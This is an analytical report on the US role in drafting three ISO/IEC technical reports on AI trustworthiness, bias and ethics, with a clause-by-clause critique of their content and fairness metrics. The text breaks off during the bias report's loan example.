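# The US role in three ISO/IEC reports on AI trustworthiness, bias and ethics (TR 24028, TR 24027 and TR 24368)

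## What are the three reports, and what part did the United States play in writing them?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are Geneva-based bodies whose members are national standards organisations, one for each country. They publish standards, which are agreed ways of making, testing and describing things, and they handle information technology through a joint committee called JTC 1. In 2017 JTC 1 created a subcommittee for artificial intelligence, SC 42. Between 2020 and 2022 SC 42 issued three technical reports on AI, covering trustworthiness, bias, and ethical and societal concerns.

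ISO/IEC published TR 24028, *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence*, on 28 May 2020. It surveys threats to AI systems and methods for making them transparent, reliable, safe and secure. TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making*, followed on 5 November 2021 and covers how to measure and treat bias from data collection through to use. TR 24368, *Overview of ethical and societal concerns*, came out on 19 August 2022. It is meant for technologists, regulators, interest groups and society at large, and states that it is not intended to promote any particular set of values.

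None of the three reports is a standard in the strict sense. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) reproduces the official definition of a standard as a consensus document, approved by a recognised body, that supplies rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. A technical report provides information but contains no requirements, so a company cannot comply with it or be certified against it. SC 42 also publishes standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI and is open to certification. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025) describes a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the auditors. The ISO/IEC catalogue can confuse newcomers because it gives the status of TR 24028 as "International Standard published", a stock label for the last stage of the process.

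The difference affects how much the US role matters, because a country has more reason to fight over a requirement that its companies will have to meet than over a survey.

### SC 42 and Working Group 3

According to the committee history by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), JTC 1 created SC 42 at a plenary meeting in Vladivostok and, in the same resolution, appointed Wael William Diab, of the United States, as its chair. Heather Benko of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) became committee manager. ANSI, a private non-profit organisation and the US member of ISO, took on the secretariat, which runs the committee. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018, and the ISO and IEC management boards completed its ratification that May.

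*Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) reports, citing people familiar with the process, that countries hotly contested the secretariat before ANSI won it. It says the first meeting went to Beijing and the chair to Diab, then a senior director at the Chinese company Huawei, as "a consolation of sorts" for China. The sources are anonymous, and one can doubt whether anyone made such a bargain. Diab's employment is more certain, and ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) gives his current employer as Futurewei, Huawei's US subsidiary.

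The "American chair" of the drafting years came from the US national body and worked for a Chinese group. ISO's guide for new chairs also tells them to act "in a purely international capacity". Both facts count against treating him as an arm of US policy. A chair can steer a meeting towards agreement and affect which topics get time, but the post is poor evidence of what the US or Chinese government got into the text.

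ISO's technical management board at first excluded societal concerns from SC 42's programme of work, which would have ruled out an ethics report. The members who met in Beijing asked the board to lift the exclusion, arguing that the term was broad and fell partly within JTC 1's scope, and the board agreed in 2018. TR 24368, the ethics report, was the first project to result. Ding and colleagues thought the wider scope, together with China's strong start in the committee, might allow Chinese organisations to influence ethical norms as well as technical ones.

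Work on trustworthiness began in a study group under David Filip of Ireland. At its second plenary, in Sunnyvale, California, in October 2018, SC 42 turned the study group into Working Group 3 (WG 3), which drafted all three reports. Filip stayed on as convenor. The secretaries ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists for the group, Barry Smith, Noleen Campbell and Aditya Mohan, also came from the Irish national body. The United States held the convenorship of Working Group 2, on data, in these years, first through Wo Chang and later through David Boyd.

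### From proposal to ballot

A technical report starts as a proposal for a new project, which a national body can put forward. The public record of who proposed these reports is limited. ISO/IEC JTC 1 names the country of origin for several proposals before the committee in October 2018: Germany for risk assessment, Canada for computational methods, and China and India for big data. It lists no country for the bias and trustworthiness projects, which were approved at the same meeting. The United States may have proposed one or both. Two American editors would be consistent with that, but would not prove it.

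Once the committee approves a project, it confirms a project editor, who keeps the master text. The editor drafts any parts that nobody else has written and adds what the working group has agreed on. The editor has real influence over wording and structure, though one who ignored the group would have little success.

Experts nominated to the working group by national bodies then write the working drafts. They take part in a personal capacity, submitting text, objecting to each other's text and arguing on calls. If a Microsoft employee or a scientist from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, wrote part of the report, it would be at this stage. Outsiders also see less of this stage than of any other. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards partly because so little public data exists on who proposes a standard and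 who helps draft it. ISO requires a user account to view SC 42's working documents.

National comments are a separate channel, through which the United States acts as a country. Its position is set by INCITS/AI, a mirror committee of American organisations that follows SC 42's work. (INCITS is the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards; it changed the group's name to INCITS/Artificial Intelligence in January 2022.) The current ISO/IEC procedural rules (2026) require each national body to settle its technical position early and to take account of all the interests concerned at home. They discourage raising substantial objections at a meeting without warning, because other delegations then have no chance to consult. Under the rules, a national body whose experts cannot agree should consider abstaining.

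Finally, the national bodies vote on the draft. Each country in a joint committee has one vote, and by default ISO/IEC require a simple majority of the voting members for approval. Ding and colleagues counted 19 countries with full membership in the spring of 2018, which gave the US about 5% of the votes. By September 2025 there were 49 voting members, and the US share had fallen to 2%. Its share in the ballots on the three reports was somewhere between those two figures. Vote shares understate a country's influence, because the rules require the committee to resolve substantial objections and not simply outvote them, but this protection applies equally to every country.

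ANSI provides the secretariat throughout these steps, which means it circulates drafts, schedules meetings and runs ballots. It does this for SC 42 and, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC JTC 1, Information technology*, for its parent JTC 1. Ding and colleagues consider the role important because international standards bodies often lack the staff or expertise to manage development on their own. The role does seem important for pace and agenda, but it is no more reason to call the resulting text American than Filip's convenorship is to call it Irish.

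### Who edited the reports

The reports do not name their editors. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) credits only the committee in its foreword. The editors' names come from the plenary summaries in JTC 1's history of the committee.

| Report | Project approved | Editors on record | Time to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24028, trustworthiness | October 2018 | Orit Levin (US) | 19 months |
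| TR 24027, bias | October 2018 | Jutta Williams (US), then Adam Leon Smith (UK) from April 2019 | 37 months |
| TR 24368, ethical and societal concerns | April 2019 | Mikael Hjalmarson (Sweden) | 40 months |

TR 24028 is the clearest American case. Orit Levin worked in Microsoft's Corporate Standards Group. ITIF's *Orit Levin*, a biography from the Washington think tank, calls her the report's project leader and credits her with more than fifteen years of international standards work, much of it in telecommunications. With Levin as editor, WG 3 had a draft ready for ballot by April 2019, six months after the project began. That was quick, but the group could start from an earlier study group's report on robustness. SC 42 reappointed her in October 2019, and the report was published in May 2020.

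The American part in the bias report, TR 24027, is harder to judge. Williams was its first editor. Two biographies, SCAI's *Jutta Williams* and IAPP's *Jutta Williams, AIGP, CIPP/E, CIPP/US*, describe her as the first chairperson and head of the US delegation to ISO for AI standards. Their wording is so similar that both probably go back to Williams herself, so they count as one source. She had worked on data protection for Google's medical AI research, and has also held posts at Facebook and Twitter. She edited the report for about six months. Smith edited it for the next two and a half years, and SC 42 reappointed Smith in 2019 and again in 2020. A first editor can set a document's outline and main definitions, which tend to survive later drafts. Only a comparison of the drafts could show whether hers did, and the drafts are not public.

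No US editor is on record for TR 24368. SC 42 confirmed Hjalmarson as its editor in April 2019 and reappointed him that October. A year later, the list of reappointed editors did not include one for the report, so it is unclear who edited it from then until its publication in 2022. In *Women in ICT Standards*, Viveka Bonde presents SC 42's work on ethical and societal concerns from 2019 to 2022 and a plan for a more practical successor to the report. Her slides are good evidence that she knew the work closely, but not that she edited the report.

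NIST belongs to the US mirror committee, but none of the editors on record for the three reports is listed as a NIST representative. Its staff may well have contributed text or comments, but any such contributions would have left no public record. A later section discusses the resemblance between NIST's own publications and the reports, which is a separate kind of evidence.

Judged by editorships alone, the American role was large in the first report, partial in the second and absent in the third. It also came through the technology industry. Levin worked on standards at Microsoft, and nothing suggests that the federal government directed her work.

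### Companies and civil society

Critics complain that companies fill standards bodies while everyone else stays outside, and the US mirror committee largely fits that description. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member list from about 2024, has 42 entries. Five are federal bodies: NIST, the Food and Drug Administration, the National Security Agency, and the departments of State and Homeland Security. Two are universities. Most of the others are companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and Diab's employer, Futurewei. The member closest to a public-interest group is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity concerned with threats to human survival. The list includes no consumer organisations, trade unions or civil-rights groups.

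The committee's officers also work for companies. INCITS's *AI*, also from about 2024, lists Rohit Israni of CertientAI as chair, with a vice chair from Google, a secretary from Accenture and an international representative from Microsoft. Google is missing from the member list, so the two pages may not date from the same time, and neither shows who belonged in 2018 or 2021, when WG 3 was drafting. The United States is supposed to weigh "all interests concerned" through this committee, but it probably didn't have many consumer advocates in those years, since its membership would have had to change greatly by 2024.

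The best-known published criticism concerns a different committee. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that experts from technology corporations dominate European standard-setting on AI and present political choices about fairness as technical ones, and that civil society has almost no say. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) is more measured and explains the causes better. Most of the experts it consulted saw prohibitive barriers to civil society's participation: the hours the work takes, the opacity and complexity of the procedure, and the influence of industry. Both publications are about European standards that will have legal force under the EU's AI Act, which gives companies more reason to take part than they have with a technical report.

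The barriers of time and opacity surely exist in SC 42 too, because its procedure is much the same. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees named participation as one of the main challenges for international standards bodies, even though they credited those bodies with broad international representation. Both can be true, because a committee can have delegates from 49 countries and still hear mostly from large companies in each of them. It is plausible that companies dominate SC 42, but nobody has published a count of its experts by employer.

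Outside organisations can also join as liaisons, which receive documents and may comment but cannot vote. Consumers International became a liaison in April 2019, and the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and non-profits, did so that October. Both joined early enough that they could have influenced the reports on bias and ethics. ISO's 2026 list has 26 organisations in the higher category of liaison, including the European Trade Union Confederation, and three in a lower category that take part only at working-group level, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Most of the others are industry associations, other standards bodies and intergovernmental organisations.

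The committee acknowledges the problem in its 2025 business plan, which lists the need to engage consumer and societal interests and to become more diverse as a challenge from the previous year. ISO/IEC JTC 1 reports that the leadership worked with liaison bodies, that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a project which is now under way, and that there is a first work plan with the World Economic Forum. It also reports that the number of participating countries, including observers, rose by 15% to 75, and that a third of the members are developing nations. More than 800 experts now take part.

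This is an odd reply, because neither the OECD nor the World Economic Forum represents consumers. The growth figures also count countries, whereas the critics were asking about interests within countries. The plan rightly concedes that widening participation is an ongoing task, but a breakdown of those 800 experts by employer would have been much more informative.

### The posts in 2026, and who has adopted the reports

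The leadership has hardly changed in nine years. Diab still chairs SC 42, with a term that runs to the end of 2027, and ANSI still holds the secretariat. In the latest full list of officers, from September 2025, Benko is committee manager, and Filip and Mohan are in charge of WG 3. INCITS's *Groups*, a listing from early 2026, confirms that INCITS/Artificial Intelligence remains the US advisory group to SC 42. Israni and his fellow officers are the group's most recent on record, but that record is about two years old.

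Several national standards bodies have added the reports to their own catalogues. A body that adopts a report usually reissues the text unchanged under a national number, and adoption does not make a technical report a requirement. India adopted the trustworthiness report in January 2022, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the Indian edition as identical to the original. Britain adopted the same report as BSI's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2022). Sweden and Norway adopted the ethics report, as SIS's *Overview of ethical and societal concerns* (2022) and Standards Norway's *SN-ISO/IEC TR 24368:2022* (2022).

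The European standards organisations adopted the bias report as CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), and Slovenia published its edition that November. The newest adoption is Singapore Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2026), an identical text that came through the country's committee for biomedical and health standards about five years after WG 3 finished the report.

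## What do the reports on trustworthiness and on ethics say, and how deep do they go?

ISO sells both reports, but the Bureau of Indian Standards has put the full text of TR 24028 online, and it issued the ethics report, TR 24368, as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Ethical and Societal Concerns* (2023). Anyone can therefore check the charge that the reports are shallow by reading them. Each covers many topics in about 40 pages. TR 24028 has good passages, particularly on explanation and over-reliance. Both reports also contain mistakes that their short length does not excuse.

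### What "trustworthiness" means in TR 24028

TR 24028 defines trustworthiness in clause 3.42 as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A note lists twelve example characteristics, including reliability, security, privacy, safety, accountability and transparency. The report defines trust separately as a user's confidence that a system will behave as intended, which a user can have even if the system does not deserve it.

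Under this definition, a system is trustworthy only in relation to someone. A hospital and a patient may expect different things of the same diagnostic program. Clause 6.1 rightly states that calling an AI trustworthy is not enough without specifying who trusts whom, and in what respect. The definition works less well for people who have no expectations of the system. WG 3 counts people as stakeholders even if they do not know that the system affecting them exists, but it does not explain how a developer could meet their expectations.

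Clause 5 surveys existing approaches, and its most useful part describes risk management. An organisation starts from its objectives, such as privacy or fairness. It then identifies what threatens each one, chooses controls against each threat, ties the controls to guidelines and keeps testing the result. The rest of the report follows this plan, with threats in clause 8 and controls in clause 9.

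Other parts of clause 5 are weaker. The clause takes from psychology the idea that trustworthiness consists of ability, integrity and benevolence. It describes integrity partly as respect for sound moral principles, but the attributes it lists for integrity include completeness, accuracy and consistency. These are qualities of a good database, and a dishonest system could have all of them.

### Threats and remedies

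The threats in clause 8 include attacks on security and privacy, bias, unpredictability, opaque models, poor specifications, mistakes in training, misuse by people and faulty hardware. The main properties that the remedies should protect are these:

| Property | Meaning in TR 24028 | How to achieve or check it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Outsiders can inspect data, features, algorithms and training methods | Disclosure suited to the inspector's knowledge; rating symbols |
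| Explainability | People can learn how a result arose and what justifies it | Interpretable models; methods that explain a finished model |
| Controllability | An operator can take over from the system | Decision-makers and subject experts at set points |
| Robustness | Performance holds up in any circumstances | Large, noisy training sets; tests suited to the task |
| Predictability | People can infer what the system will do next | Questionnaires, reaction times, tracking of users' gaze |
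| Privacy | No intrusion through undue gathering or use of data | Removal of identifying details; agreements on data use |
| Security | Only authorised people and systems get access to data | Protected areas of hardware; filtering of training data |

Explainability gets the fullest treatment. WG 3 distinguishes three kinds of explanation and illustrates them with a credit decision in which the applicant's gender weighed heavily. That fact is a partial causal explanation, but it doesn't show how gender relates to creditworthiness or what standard could justify a lender's use of it. Clause 9.3.7 then offers criteria for judging explanations, including two that an engineer can test. Similar cases should get similar explanations, and removing the factor ranked most important should change the output sharply.

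Elsewhere the technical content is less dependable. Clause 8.8.2.5 describes the F1 score, a common measure of a classifier, as the ideal cut-off between precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the system flags). The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), and does not pick a cut-off. Clause 9.7 gives a standard definition of reliability but then restates it as producing the same outputs for the same inputs, which would count a broken thermometer that always reads 20 degrees as reliable.

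Clause 8.2.3, on adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to fool a model, contains a worse error. The drafters write that such attacks depend on close knowledge of a network's internal structure. Yet they cite a 2018 paper with "Reliable Attacks Against Black-Box Machine Learning Models" in its title, and black-box attacks need no such knowledge. A company that believed the clause could conclude that keeping its model secret was a good defence.

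### Data poisoning, from threat to remedy

Clause 8.2.2 covers data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data so that the model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. Models that keep learning from new data online are especially exposed. The clause gives no example, but an email filter that learns from its users' reports could be attacked this way. An attacker could open thousands of accounts and use them to mark their own spam as wanted mail until the filter lets it through.

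The report covers the remedy in one sentence: proper filtering of the training data can help to remove anomalous records and limit the damage. The engineer still has to decide what counts as anomalous. A loose filter lets through poisoned records that a careful attacker has made to look ordinary, while a strict filter also discards unusual but genuine records, including those of people who are rare in the data, and so may introduce bias. Clause 9.7, meanwhile, recommends training on large datasets that include noisy data.

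WG 3 does not discuss how to reconcile these aims. It gives no filtering method, target error rate or test of whether the filter worked. Clause 9, on mitigation, gives the engineer no further help because it has no subclause on security.

### What the missing levels leave undecided

TR 24028's scope clause excludes "the specification of levels of trustworthiness", so an engineer can use the report to make a decent list of concerns but not to decide when a system is good enough to release. For example, a robust classifier should give consistent results on inputs that are "not too different" from known ones, but the report does not define how different that is. Clause 9.10.2.7 proposes comparing a system with human performance and accepting it if its statistics are no worse than a defined threshold, but does not specify whether the threshold for a self-driving car should come from an average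 driver or a good one. Two suppliers could both follow the advice and sell products of very different quality. Hardware engineers are better off, because clause 9.8 refers them to IEC 61508, a safety standard with levels that can be certified.

WG 3 had a respectable reason for the exclusion. According to clause 10, quantifiable measurements of quality "are yet to be established", and any level set without them would have been arbitrary. Clause 4 lists helping the standards community to find gaps as one of the report's goals, and the report does this fairly well. It points out that ISO's existing model of data quality does not cover bias, that testers often have no sure way to tell whether a non-deterministic system has passed a test, and that there is no agreed classification of stakeholders. Unfortunately, the gaps are scattered through the text, and the conclusions mention only the missing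 measurements.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Clause 8.9.1 takes terms from Parasuraman and Riley, who studied how people work with automation. Misuse is relying on a system too much, as when a driver stops watching the road. Disuse is relying on it too little, as when a driver overrides a car that was behaving correctly and causes an accident. Abuse is setting up a system without enough regard for its users, for example by making it hard for the driver to override.

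In clause 6.1 of TR 24368, WG 3 repeats the terms from TR 24028 with two errors. It cites clause 9.9.1 of TR 24028, which does not exist. The contents list in BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020) confirms that the correct number is 8.9.1. More seriously, WG 3 redefines "abuse" as using a system in an area for which nobody designed or tested it, which moves the blame from the designer to the customer. The new definition therefore excludes a manufacturer whose car will not hand back control, which is abuse under TR 24028.

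The best observation on the subject, in clause 9.11.4 of TR 24028, is that very reliable automation encourages people to depend on it, as in aviation, so improving a system can lead to failure in situations it was not built to handle. TR 24028 advises developers to take a "nuanced view" of maximising reliability and similar qualities, and to draw on research into how people use computers. Many longer documents on trustworthy AI treat trust as something to increase without limit.

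### The 14 themes of TR 24368

Clause 6 of TR 24368 groups principles for AI into 14 themes. The structure comes from a survey by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center of 36 sets of AI principles published between 2016 and 2019. WG 3 added themes mostly from ISO 26000, ISO's guidance on social responsibility.

| Main source | Themes |
|---|---|
| Berkman Klein survey | Accountability; fairness and non-discrimination; transparency and explainability; professional responsibility; promotion of human values; privacy; safety and security; human control of technology |
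| ISO 26000 | Community involvement and development; respect for the rule of law; respect for international norms of behaviour; environmental sustainability; labour practices |
| ISO 9241-210, on designing for users | Human centred design |

The additions from ISO 26000 are useful. The labour practices theme covers people who label training data or moderate disturbing content, surveillance of remote workers, and collective bargaining over AI. The rule of law theme includes the point that organisations can comply with laws even where nobody enforces them.

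Each theme gets a short description and usually a list of aspects. WG 3 acknowledges in clause 6.1 that principles within a theme can contradict each other, but does not work through a single conflict. An overview could have explained one in a paragraph, such as the conflict between privacy and fairness. Privacy includes collecting as little data as possible, while fairness includes data that reflect the members of different groups, so a developer may need to record people's ethnicity to check fairness but avoid recording it to respect privacy.

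### Three ethical theories in under a page

Clause 4.3 introduces virtue ethics (which judges conduct by character), utilitarianism (by consequences) and deontology (by rules). WG 3 identifies a main disadvantage of each. Virtue ethics offers no specific instructions, so calling an AI "honest" means little without a mechanism that makes it so. Utilitarianism permits harming some people for the good of the whole, and things like dignity are hard to quantify. Deontology relies on universal rules, which are hard to derive and can fail in unfamiliar settings.

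This would be adequate for a first lesson if the details were right. Clause 4.3.3 states that utilitarianism "supports murder" in the trolley problem, where a driver can steer a runaway vehicle away from several people and towards one. The report cites Philippa Foot's 1967 article, but Foot took it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the one. She asked why that seems right when other ways of killing one person to save five seem wrong. Calling the driver's choice murder assumes that it is wrong, which most people reject.

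The account of deontology is no better. Its example is equality of opportunity, under which "the people who qualify for an opportunity are equally likely to do so". Read literally, this means people who qualify are equally likely to qualify. The drafters presumably meant that qualified people should have the same chance whatever group they belong to.

The theories support practical advice only once. Clause 7.1.3 observes that if large enough benefits can outweigh any harm, no application is ever off limits, so it suggests that organisations also list uses they will never pursue. The accompanying claim that AI principles "tend to be utilitarian" is odd, because the subtitle of the Berkman Klein survey refers to "rights-based approaches".

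### The review process and the questions

Clause 7.2 describes a five-step review: identify the ethical issue, get the facts, compare possible actions, decide and act, and reflect on the outcome. These steps would suit almost any decision. Clause 7.1.4 is more specific. It suggests one team to review routine cases and a senior body for hard ones, a procedure for flagging projects, a record of precedents, and monitoring after release. A company with no ethics process could build one from these suggestions, but the clause doesn't specify whether an unfavourable verdict stops a project.

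Clause 8.2 then lists about 90 questions, arranged under human rights and the 14 themes. Some are good because a team can find the answer and act on it, such as whether the system can be disabled if it deviates from the intended outcome, or whether the training data is representative of the affected population. Others invite only one reply, such as "Is the organization open and trustworthy?" No question comes with guidance on what counts as an adequate answer.

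Clause 8.2.13 includes the question of whether the judiciary understands AI well enough to ensure respect for the rule of law. The question doesn't belong there, because no developer can settle it, and clause 8 is about building and using AI and introduces its questions as part of an organisation's management process. A justice ministry might well ask it, though, and the report's stated audience does include regulators and society at large.

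### Fourteen use cases

Annex B applies the themes to 14 cases, including lorries driving in convoy, traffic monitoring in a Chinese city, chatbots in mental health care, credit scoring, facial recognition, medical implants and software that filters job applications. Each case has a description, a few lines of concerns and a list of relevant themes, but no recommendation.

The second case shows how little the themes constrain the analysis. It describes cameras used to infer people's emotions and intentions from their faces and gestures. It lists poor resolution, bad lighting, crowds and the rarity of unwanted behaviour as technical problems, but does not mention whether anyone can reliably read intentions from a face. Clause 6.2.4 calls for assessing the scientific validity of a system's predictions under the theme of professional responsibility, but this case omits that theme. The entry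 on facial recognition lists privacy as the only concern and does not mention whether the software works equally well for everyone.

The annex also has a numbering error that suggests hurried editing. Five cases cite clause 6.2.10 for the rule of law, which is in 6.2.11, and one cites 6.2.13 for labour practices, which are in 6.2.14. Someone probably inserted a theme late and nobody updated the annex.

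### American material in the two reports

Little in the text of TR 24028 shows that its editor was American. Its bibliography includes a 2015 NIST evaluation of software that classifies faces by gender, as an example of benchmarking. Clause 5.5 covers trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that Intel builds into chips and Microsoft offers in its cloud. No public draft shows who wrote the clause, so it is unclear whether a company influenced it.

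TR 24368 had a Swedish editor, but it took eight of its 14 themes from a US source, a Harvard survey. The US government barely appears in the report. Annex A summarises 46 further documents by region and lists three under "North America", compared with five for Singapore. The three are a Canadian government directive on automated decisions, the policy principles of the Information Technology Industry Council (a US trade association), and an IBM study. The US Department of Defense had already adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, but the annex does not list them.

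This is not good evidence of policy, because the annex is a loose collection. It includes a podcast transcript, a Russian bank's press release and an article about access to computing power in Africa, and it lists Mexico's AI strategy under South America. Most likely, contributors sent in what they knew and nobody from the US government sent anything.

### Is it fair to ask more of an overview?

Annex A of TR 24368 quotes an article in which AI4DA, an organisation concerned with AI in developing countries, complains that ethics documents came mostly from rich countries and neglected care, welfare and solidarity. Readers can apply the same criticism to the report itself. WG 3 addressed part of the criticism by including five entries each for Africa and South America. But Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition, and Buddhism appear only in the annex, while the main text explains three Western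 theories and briefly mentions care ethics.

Annex A of TR 24028 notes that much of the earlier work on technology and society is at a higher level than standards that would let people determine how much to trust a product. TR 24028 is also at a higher level than such standards, given what its scope leaves out.

TR 24028 and TR 24368 should not be faulted for lacking thresholds. Under their scope clauses, both are overviews without requirements, and TR 24368 is not supposed to advocate any set of values. A neutral committee can hardly rank privacy above fairness for the whole world.

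The reply does not justify errors. An overview may leave things out, but what it includes should be right, and neutrality between ethical theories requires describing each of them fairly. TR 24368 is also less neutral than its scope suggests. Clause 6.2.8 requires AI to enable "a democratic, flourishing and equitable society", and clause 5 treats human rights as moral principles to which everyone is entitled. These are value judgements, though good ones. Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint that European committees present political choices as technical ones applies to some extent here too.

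Both reports borrow definitions from standards in unrelated fields, a practice that is often criticized but does harm only where the meaning doesn't carry over. TR 24368 takes its definition of "value chain" from a standard on the carbon footprint of seafood, "organization" from one on ship recycling and "security" from one on image compression. Standards writers reuse definitions to keep terms consistent, and the seafood definition (activities or parties that create or receive value) works well. TR 24028 defines an algorithm as a "set of rules for transforming the logical representation of data", which comes from a standard for magnetic tape cartridges. That definition suits the compression of data on a tape much better than it suits a program that learns from examples.

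### Later documents

SC 42 has since published documents on several subjects that TR 24028 only surveys. They include guidance on AI risk management (ISO/IEC 23894, 2023), a specification on controllability (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) and a separate series on the robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC 24029). The later document closest to the concerns in TR 24368 is ISO/IEC 42005 (2025), which guides organisations in assessing how an AI system affects people and society.

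The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's original survey, *Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), still lists it as current. Even a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 must decide for itself how robust its model needs to be.

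## How does the bias report define, measure and treat bias, and do its tests hold up?

TR 24027 is the most technical of the three reports, and its formulas and two worked examples let readers check it more strictly than the other two. It explains well where bias comes from. It is weaker on testing, because it leaves out a basic result about its own formulas and draws a confident conclusion from very few people.

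### A neutral definition

ISO/IEC defines bias in clause 3.2.2 as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" compared with others. Treatment includes perceiving, predicting and deciding. The definition is neutral, so a spam filter counts as biased against spam. Clause 5.3 gives the example of a university that hires mostly people with relevant qualifications, which is biased but can be fair. Rejecting every candidate would be unfair without being biased.

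This lets an engineer measure a difference before anyone decides whether it is wrong. It also departs from legal usage. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Watch*, an assessment for the European Commission, that the EU's AI Act ties the word "bias" to discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights. SC 42's term "unwanted bias" is closer to that meaning.

The introduction to TR 24027 explains unwanted bias as bias that was not intended in the system's objectives. Under a literal reading, if a lender designed its system to exclude immigrants, that bias would not count as unwanted. WG 3 surely did not mean this, and clause 8.2.2 tells organisations to consider equality law when they set requirements. But the definition lets the system's owner, not the applicants who are refused loans, decide what is unwanted.

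WG 3 was hesitant to define fairness. Clause 5.1 of TR 24027 describes it as treatment or outcomes that respect established facts, beliefs and norms and do not result from favouritism or unjust discrimination. Two pages later, clause 5.3 leaves the word undefined because ideas of fairness vary between cultures, generations and political opinions. Nine months later, the same working group defined it in clause 3.7 of TR 24368, in terms close to the earlier description. Leaving it undefined was the better choice, because a definition that ties fairness to established norms gives the wrong answer where those norms are unfair.

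### Where unwanted bias comes from

Clause 6 sorts the sources of bias into human cognition, data and engineering decisions, and bias in human cognition can cause bias in the other two. For example, an engineer who assumes that brides wear white may use a white dress to identify wedding photos, and the system will then miss weddings in cultures where brides wear other colors. Data can also be biased without anyone's prejudice, as when a broken sensor sends false readings.

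The best example is a parole model that learns to predict reoffending from records of arrests and convictions, which do not show who committed crimes. If the police arrest too many people from one group, the model will overestimate the risk for that group. Clause 6.3.3 adds the problem that nobody knows whether the prisoners who were not released would have reoffended.

The report's discussion of engineering decisions is useful because they get less attention in public debate. A developer who replaces height and weight with body mass index may disadvantage weightlifters. A manually set cut-off can become wrong when the model is updated. Models can also exaggerate an imbalance in their data, for example by turning a split of 60% men and 40% women into 80% and 20% in the results.

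Soler Garrido and colleagues call the report's coverage of sources of bias comprehensive. They compare it with IEEE 7003, then a draft standard from the engineering association IEEE, which sorts biases by mechanism, such as omission or skew. WG 3 sorts them by where they enter the system, which helps a developer find the likely problems at each stage of work. The praise seems right overall, though some entries are poor. WG 3 spends two sentences and no example on Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a trend found within each. It also claims in clause 6.3.2.3 that most statistical methods assume normally distributed data, but random forests, which it suggests in clause 8.3.3.1, do not.

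### Four fairness metrics

Clause 7 covers how to measure bias. For a loan decision, let Y = 1 if an applicant is creditworthy and Ŷ = 1 if the model accepts the application. A is the applicant's group, and m and n are any two groups. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of uncreditworthy applicants whom it accepts.

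- Equalized odds: for y = 1 and also for y = 0, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=m) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=n). Both TPR and FPR are equal across groups.
- Equality of opportunity: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=m) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=n). Only TPR has to be equal.
- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ=ŷ | A=m) = P(Ŷ=ŷ | A=n). The model accepts the same share of each group, whatever their creditworthiness.
- Predictive equality: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A=m) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A=n). Only FPR has to be equal.

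The formulas are correct, but the text around them twice calls Y "the input", when Y is the outcome the model is meant to predict.

Three of the four metrics depend on Y, so they can miss unfairness if the records of Y are biased. A parole model could satisfy equalized odds against arrest records and still be unfair to a group that the police arrest too often. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it ignores Y, but WG 3 acknowledges in clause 7.5 that the predictions may then be much better for one group than for another. WG 3 covers every part of this argument in clauses 6 and 7 but does not connect them. Connecting them would have helped readers choose a metric.

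The procedure in clause 7.1 is sound. Before testing, an organisation chooses the groups, the metrics and the largest difference it will allow, which WG 3 calls delta. If it chose them afterwards, it could pick whichever metric it had passed. WG 3 also advises checking combinations of characteristics, since a system can be unbiased by gender and by race but biased, for example, against black women. WG 3 gives no guidance on how large delta should be.

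### The first loan example

Annex A applies the procedure to a bank whose loan officers have rejected 25% of applications from immigrants. The bank decides in advance to test for demographic parity and equality of opportunity, each to within 2 percentage points, because it considers turning away good applicants worse than accepting bad ones. Its first model rejects 20% of immigrants and 10% of others, so it fails. The bank then removes "sensitive factors" from the training data and retests. The table shows the retest results alongside those from the annex's other example.

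| | Example 1: immigrants | Example 1: others | Example 2: immigrants | Example 2: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Creditworthy | 90 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Accepted | 88 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| TPR | 88/90 = 97.8% | 89/90 = 98.9% | 65/80 = 81.3% | 65/70 = 92.9% |
| FPR | 0/10 = 0% | 1/10 = 10% | 5/20 = 25% | 5/30 = 16.7% |

In the first example, the model rejects 12 immigrants and 10 others, a gap of exactly 2 points, and the true positive rates differ by 1.1 points. The model passes both tests, and WG 3 concludes that the bank can consider it unbiased and deploy it.

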